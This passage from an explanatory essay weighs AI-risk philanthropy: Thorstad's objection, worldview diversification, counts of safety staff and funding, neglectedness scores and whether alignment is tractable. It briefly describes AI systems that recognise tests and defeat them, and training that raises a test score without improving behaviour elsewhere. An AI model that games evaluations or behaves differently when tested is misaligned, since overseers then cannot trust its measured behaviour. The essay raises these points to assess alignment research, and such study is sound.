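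Persistence accounts for almost all the difference, and it is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. Another report from What We Owe the Future argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for at least millions of years. This claim is about feasibility, so the likelihood still has to be estimated. If there is a 1% chance that the values last a million years and they otherwise vanish quickly, their expected persistence is about 10,000 years. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* points out that when unlikely outcomes account for most of the expected value, good data about them are especially hard to get.

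These three factors measure the value of success, while the ITN framework measures what additional work would achieve. MacAskill and colleagues show how to combine the two. In the example, the 100,000s belongs under importance, while tractability and neglectedness determine how much another dollar raises the campaign's chance of success. Contingency overlaps with neglectedness. If other campaigners would soon win the same concession, their efforts reduce contingency, and a scorer who also lowers the problem's neglectedness score because of them may count them twice.

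A campaign like this can matter greatly even if humanity's survival was never in doubt. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses that possibility to argue against Maxipok. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or far worse. If many futures are middling, improving one of them may do more good than making survival slightly more likely, and a scale score based on extinction risk alone will not count that benefit.

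### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect less from reducing it, because a change can last only as long as humanity does. He takes his basic model from Ord, who found in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) that the value of reducing risk came out "large, but not overwhelming".

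In the model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, for a total of v/r. If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks, the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

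The r cancels because a higher risk leaves more risk to remove but also shortens the future that would be saved. If the risk is 20% a century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of value. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which gains half a century of value. If the risk is 2%, survival is worth 50 centuries and halving the risk adds one point, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century of value.

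The pessimist's case for reducing risk is even weaker when cuts are measured in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Permanently cutting every century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century. Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth almost 50,000 times the present century at a risk of 0.2%, but only 4.5 times at 20%.

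The most promising reply is that risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", a dangerous period in which its technology has outrun its ability to control it, and risk may fall sharply for any civilisation that gets through. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the astronomical value of cutting risk, but only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. His results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, with risk at 20% a century during the dangerous period, are as follows, in centuries of present value:

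| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for two centuries, the value of acting now depends almost entirely on how safe the world becomes afterwards. Later safety hardly matters if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, because humanity will almost certainly not survive it.

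Thorstad doubts that risk will fall by the factor of hundreds or thousands that the reply needs. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but gives little detail on how that would reduce risk so much. Greater unity among nations, for example, would give a large country at most about 20 times as much reason to care about everyone's survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that richer societies have more to lose and so spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the pessimists mostly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally.

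A well-controlled superintelligence might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk, a possibility Thorstad mentions but sets aside. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity will need such a "game-changer", since dealing with one risk at a time will not be enough. If AI is that game-changer, getting it right is worth far more than preventing an equally likely pandemic, because success would also lower all later risks. But the usual version of this idea puts civilisation under a single controlling authority, and 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of problems. The argument holds only if the authority is strong enough to keep risk low for thousands of years and trustworthy enough that its rule is not itself a catastrophe.

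### Counting only people alive now

The case for AI safety doesn't have to rely on any of this. About 8 billion people are alive, and if they have 40 years left on average, human extinction now would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save 320 million years in expectation. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the minimum standard for the organization's health grants as one year of healthy life per $100.

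The table applies that price to the same 0.1-point cut under three views of what is at stake. It assumes a constant population of 8 billion in Thorstad's model and future lives of 70 years in the last row.

| What is at stake | Years of life saved by a 0.1-point cut | Spending justified at $100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 320 million | $32 billion |
| Thorstad's basic model, 20% risk a century | 4 billion | $400 billion |
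| 100 trillion future lives | 7 trillion | $700 trillion |

The last figure is several times the world's annual output, so it can't be used to set a budget. The first is more useful. To match the health grants when counting only people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 32,000. Thorstad's objection concerns only the value of later centuries, so it doesn't affect that comparison.

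Timing matters more if only people alive today count. If the risk is spread evenly over the next century, many of them will have died before a catastrophe comes, and the benefit falls to roughly a quarter. A loss of control that left people alive but powerless would also take away fewer years of life than extinction. And people alive now could gain a great deal from advanced AI, especially in medicine, so on this view those gains have to be weighed against any safety measure that delays it. Even after a tenfold reduction for these reasons, $1 billion would need to lower the risk by only about one chance in 3,200. Whether it would lower the risk that much is uncertain, and is a question about tractability.

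### Dividing the budget

A funder who accepted the last row of the table would spend almost everything on existential risk. Open Philanthropy chose not to, and Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morality and method that favours one kind of giving. Estimates of how much good a donation does can differ by huge factors between worldviews. At the time, GiveWell's top charity saved a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages improved hens' lives at a cost equivalent to one cent per hen-year. Per dollar, the campaigns would be 10,000 times as good to someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's, but worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter.

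That seems to favour backing the best guess. A philanthropist, unlike an investor, faces no special penalty for losing everything, and even a 1% chance that one worldview is 10,000 times better makes it the best bet. Karnofsky's first argument for dividing the budget instead was that returns diminish. He guessed that in a cause such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would do only twice the good. If there are ten worldviews, a tenth of the budget might do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one then yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while dividing it equally yields 5 + 9 = 14.

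With these numbers, concentrating on the best worldview is better once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument against concentrating fails when the gap is orders of magnitude, and Bostrom's argument implies a gap far larger than that. Karnofsky tended to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable in expected value because he distrusted the methods that produce such gaps. A reader who trusts those methods has no reason to accept that the worldviews are comparable.

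His second answer doesn't require a common measure. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on each person's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's numbers, the rich person loses only half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while the others gain far more.

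There were also practical reasons to fund several causes. Staff who already know several causes can expand whichever one later looks best. Karnofsky also thought his AI grants would probably achieve nothing, so a funder that made only grants like these might never have a success to judge its methods by. None of this applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

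In this system AI risk competes mainly with other catastrophic risks, and ITN estimates help to choose among them. The total budget for catastrophic risks is a separate decision. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed splitting the capital into "buckets" according to the credibility of each worldview, the total value at stake and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. Because the value at stake is one of the criteria, the size of the future still affects the split, though credibility and fairness limit its influence.

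Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that if worldviews bargain over a budget, the resulting relative values depend on accidents such as who negotiates harder. He suspects that a funder would often do better to ask directly how much it values different outcomes and pursue the total value. The number of worldviews is also partly a choice, so dividing concern for the future into two, one about survival and one about values, might win it a larger share of the budget, much as splitting a problem can raise its rank.

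Coefficient Giving now defends the policy mainly by arguing that moral outlooks may share no common scale. Rethink Priorities points out that a contractualist, who asks which principles people could reasonably reject, may favour malaria nets, but not because of the number of healthy years they save. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving divides money among them by how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula. It accepts that the result will not maximise impact by any single standard, and says it might choose differently if one worldview came to dominate.

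AI spending has become large even under this policy. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In July 2026 it also made a one-time increase in that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, from $175 million to $1 billion. One of its executives saw the GiveWell money as a modest form of worldview diversification, while another thought ordinary cost-effectiveness was enough to justify it.

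The main reason for the surge was an expectation that much more philanthropic money would arrive in later years, and AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health aid, so money set aside for such aid may do more good if spent soon.

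## Whether AI risk is still neglected, and whether work reduces it

How neglected AI risk looks depends on whose work is counted. The narrowest count includes only people whose job is to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Wider counts add safety teams at AI companies, government institutes, and researchers who make AI more reliable for other reasons. In the 80,000 Hours rubric, neglectedness covers only effort deliberately aimed at the problem, and other effort falls under solvability. But at an AI company, it is hard to tell whose effort is deliberate.

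### Counting people

Hilton estimated that 300 people worked directly on AI risk in 2022, using a strict definition that excluded people still training for the field and those who, like him, only wrote about the problem. Even so, his 90% confidence interval ran from 100 to 1,500, partly because deciding which research agendas counted as AI safety required judgment.

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted people by organisation instead. He listed about 115 organisations and guessed the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

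The total on his list depends heavily on who counts as a safety worker. AI companies account for about 110 of the 1,100, and British, American and EU government bodies for about 135, so counting only independent staff gives roughly 850. The company numbers are the least certain. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind had 30. One reader found both numbers surprisingly low, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese had included only teams that work on safety full time, and he agreed that part-time contributors could add a lot to the count.

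Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to earlier years were all upward, and inferred that the 2025 figure was probably 50 to 100% too low as well, which would put the total at 1,650 to 2,200 people. McAleese attributed some of the revisions to a cruder model, which applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since it was founded.

In February 2026, Qureshi wrote that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks. She used a wider definition than McAleese because his list covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. The estimates of 300, 1,100 and a few thousand are therefore not comparable, and they don't show that the field grew tenfold in four years. The best like-for-like comparison is between McAleese's own estimates, which rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about one and a half doublings.

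### Money committed, pledged and spent

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Hilton put 2020 funding at $50 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a platform for small grants, lists 13 funders whose giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Commitments, some lasting several years |
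| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; in June it was finalising $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A maximum that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | A target; it had raised $60M by August |
| Eight others | $67M | $202M | Mixed |

The 2026 total is probably too high. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million, Astralis only the $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic no more than in 2025, the total falls to about $1.5 billion. Some money also appears twice, because these funders give to one another. And some of the commitments cover more than one year. Coefficient Giving, for example, recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

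The gap between wealth and grants is far wider at the foundations and funds that the AI companies have created. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its giving has since sped up. It approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But those sums cover all its causes, including $50 million for 163 American community nonprofits, which OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced in October. AI safety comes under its AI resilience programme, which also funds biosecurity and work on how AI affects young people. By November the Foundation had not published a list of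 that programme's grants.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The company has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund, with no timetable for giving the money away. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will more than match, but many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027. Nobody has promised any particular share of this money to AI safety, and charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive some of it (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Almost none of this money belongs in a neglectedness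 score for 2026, but a donor deciding whether to give now or in 2028 should take it into account.

Money may already be less scarce than people who can spend it well. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, argues this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and thought that for each one he failed to hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who had evaluated grants for another funder was puzzled, and named five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser replied that such groups might be awaiting review, might want a wider mix of funders, or might spend the extra money usefully but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason would be a sign of diminishing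 returns.

### The comparison with spending on capabilities

People who call AI safety neglected often compare it with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, more than 40 times what Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in the whole year. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety.

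The ratio between safety and capabilities spending doesn't measure what another dollar for safety would achieve. If both kinds of spending rose a hundredfold, the ratio would stay the same, but the next safety dollar would do far less good under logarithmic returns. If investors halved capabilities spending, safety would look twice as well funded by this measure, even though nobody had done more safety research.

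Capabilities spending still affects the case through the other two factors, scale and solvability. Faster progress can raise the risk, which counts under scale, and leave less time to reduce it, which lowers solvability. It can also make safety research easier by giving researchers more capable systems to study and use.

### Scoring AI risk again

AI scored 26.6 in the original worked example, based on a 10% risk, resources of $50 million a year, and the assumption that doubling effort would remove 1% of the risk. The table changes only the resources figure. It values staff at the rubric's rate of $100,000 per worker.

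| Resources | Neglectedness | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (2020) | 6.6 | 26.6 |
| $500 million (slightly below 2025) | 4.6 | 24.6 |
| $1.5 billion (2026, cautious) | 3.6 | 23.6 |
| 400 staff (2022) | 6.8 | 26.8 |
| 1,100 staff (2025) | 5.9 | 25.9 |

If spending is $500 million rather than $50 million, the neglectedness score is two points lower and the next dollar does a tenth as much good. At $1.5 billion, it does a thirtieth as much, and one extra worker's chance of preventing a catastrophe falls from one in 500,000 to one in 15 million. Judged by staff alone, the score fell by less than one point between 2022 and 2025. If money and people complement each other in the way 80,000 Hours once suggested, someone choosing a career should look at the staff rows and a donor at the money rows. In that case, the argument for working on AI safety has weakened much less than the argument for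 donating to it.

A higher score for scale cannot make up for all of the lost points, because raising the estimated risk of catastrophe from 10% to 100% adds only two. If the estimate stays at 10%, the 2026 total remains at 26.6 only if doubling the effort removes 30% of the risk instead of 1%. That is possible, since the 1% was a guess, but it needs evidence.

AI risk still looks neglected next to the older causes. Global health gets about 200 times as much money as AI risk, down from 6,000 times. The gap between AI and engineered pandemics is now much smaller. Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity by September 2026, perhaps a fifth of its AI total for the year. Ord put the risk from AI at three times the risk from pandemics. If those grants were all the money in both fields, and doubling a field's funding removed the same share of either risk, the next dollar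 would do somewhat more good in biosecurity. There is other money, however, and government spending on ordinary outbreaks may have used up some of the best approaches to preventing pandemics. Still, a donor can no longer rank AI above pandemics on neglectedness.

### Neglect by type of work

The totals combine kinds of work that attract very different amounts of money. Some people in the field think technical research is now well funded and political advocacy is not. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview, which advises large donors, counted American policy advocacy among the "underfunded priority areas" it supported in 2025.

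The gap has legal and institutional causes. American law forbids private foundations from paying for election campaigns and tightly limits their support for lobbying. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in August 2026, their reasons included friction over grants close to policy and over grants to individuals and companies.

McAleese's list supports the same conclusion. The organisations he labels as advocacy had 79 staff in 2025, against about 600 in technical research, which makes advocacy about 1.8 points more neglected. His total of 500 non-technical staff is a misleading measure of advocacy because most of them do research or work in governance.

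AI risk may be becoming less neglected. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is almost as much as the whole field received in 2020. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules such groups campaign for, so advocacy independent of the AI companies may still be very short of money. Coefficient Giving evidently worries about the same conflict of interest. By default, it now donates its equity in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest.

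Low spending alone does not make advocacy a priority, just as it does not for the field as a whole. Anyone who scores advocacy as neglected because its budget is small must also estimate how much of the risk it could remove, and opponents can spend money to cancel its effect. Technical research is also funded unevenly. Muehlhauser wanted dozens of new projects, including more outside auditors and technology for verifying international agreements, but had received no good applications for many of them. A person able to start one of these projects would add more than another donor could.

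### Whether alignment can be solved in time

In 2016, Karnofsky was unsure whether useful technical work existed yet. It clearly does now, and the debate is about whether researchers can finish enough of it. The central problem is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody is on course to solve the alignment problem. Developers create AI systems by training them, so they do not choose a system's goals directly and cannot identify them by inspecting it afterwards. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on one much smarter than its makers, and that failure would leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to advanced AI development. They think another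 year of technical research would solve very little, and that what matters is political work to gain time.

Jan Leike made the opposite case in December 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He thought researchers only needed a system good enough at alignment research to make further progress, and safe enough to trust with it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. He expected that checking such a system's work would be easier than doing it, and that researchers could test their methods on real models and improve them based on what failed.

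The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is even more confident. Qureshi reports that he has called worries about extinction "preposterous" and argued that engineers can make AI safe. His view is no reason to fund more safety research, because extra research adds nothing if engineers will solve the problem anyway. It also adds nothing if the problem is hopeless. A solvability score has to average over these cases and the ones in between. If half of a 10% risk comes from scenarios in which no research could have helped, and doubling the effort removes 2% of the other half, it removes only 1% of the total risk.

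The best 2026 evidence for steady progress comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May. Working with older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, a very different situation from giving advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

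This work partly supports each side. It is the kind of trial and error that Leike hoped for, and it produced a method that also worked outside the test. Yet the most obvious method improved the test result without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, and a developer who had run only that test would not have known. In his *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the same company's models, so this suggests that the success in May was not typical.

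Together the two make it hard to argue that technical work achieves nothing. They provide much less evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry, which concerns systems that can recognise a test and defeat it. Neither estimates what share of the risk another doubling of research would remove, let alone shows that that share has risen from 1% to 30%.

If researchers need more time, developers could slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in December and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. This estimate comes from a model, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff achieve during the delay. Still, it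 suggests that a pause by a single developer would do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The result doesn't count against an agreement that binds all the leading developers, though that would be far harder to get.

### Work that makes things worse

Safety work can also increase the risk. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train AI systems from human feedback. The technique later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, and the money that followed sped up the industry. The technique's defenders can answer that somebody would have developed it anyway, and that it gave safety researchers far better systems to study.

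It is also unclear whether grants meant to reduce AI risk have done so. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, starting in 2017, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Whether it did harm depends on how OpenAI would have developed without the grant, and the company had other wealthy backers.

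Safety research may also do less direct harm by reassuring regulators who would otherwise have stepped in, and clumsy advocacy may turn a political party against the cause. Concern about such harms led the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, to set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026. The fund asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was in dispute and to give a positive opinion, a negative one or none, though their advice is not binding.

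The 80,000 Hours scale cannot represent such a dispute. Its solvability score is a logarithm, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so work that does harm on balance has no score. Work that might do harm is scored only by its average effect. Suppose doubling the effort has a two-in-three chance of cutting the risk by 3% and a one-in-three chance of raising it by 3%. The average is a 1% cut, which scores 4, the same as a certain 1% cut. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average effect and the value of the next dollar are both zero.
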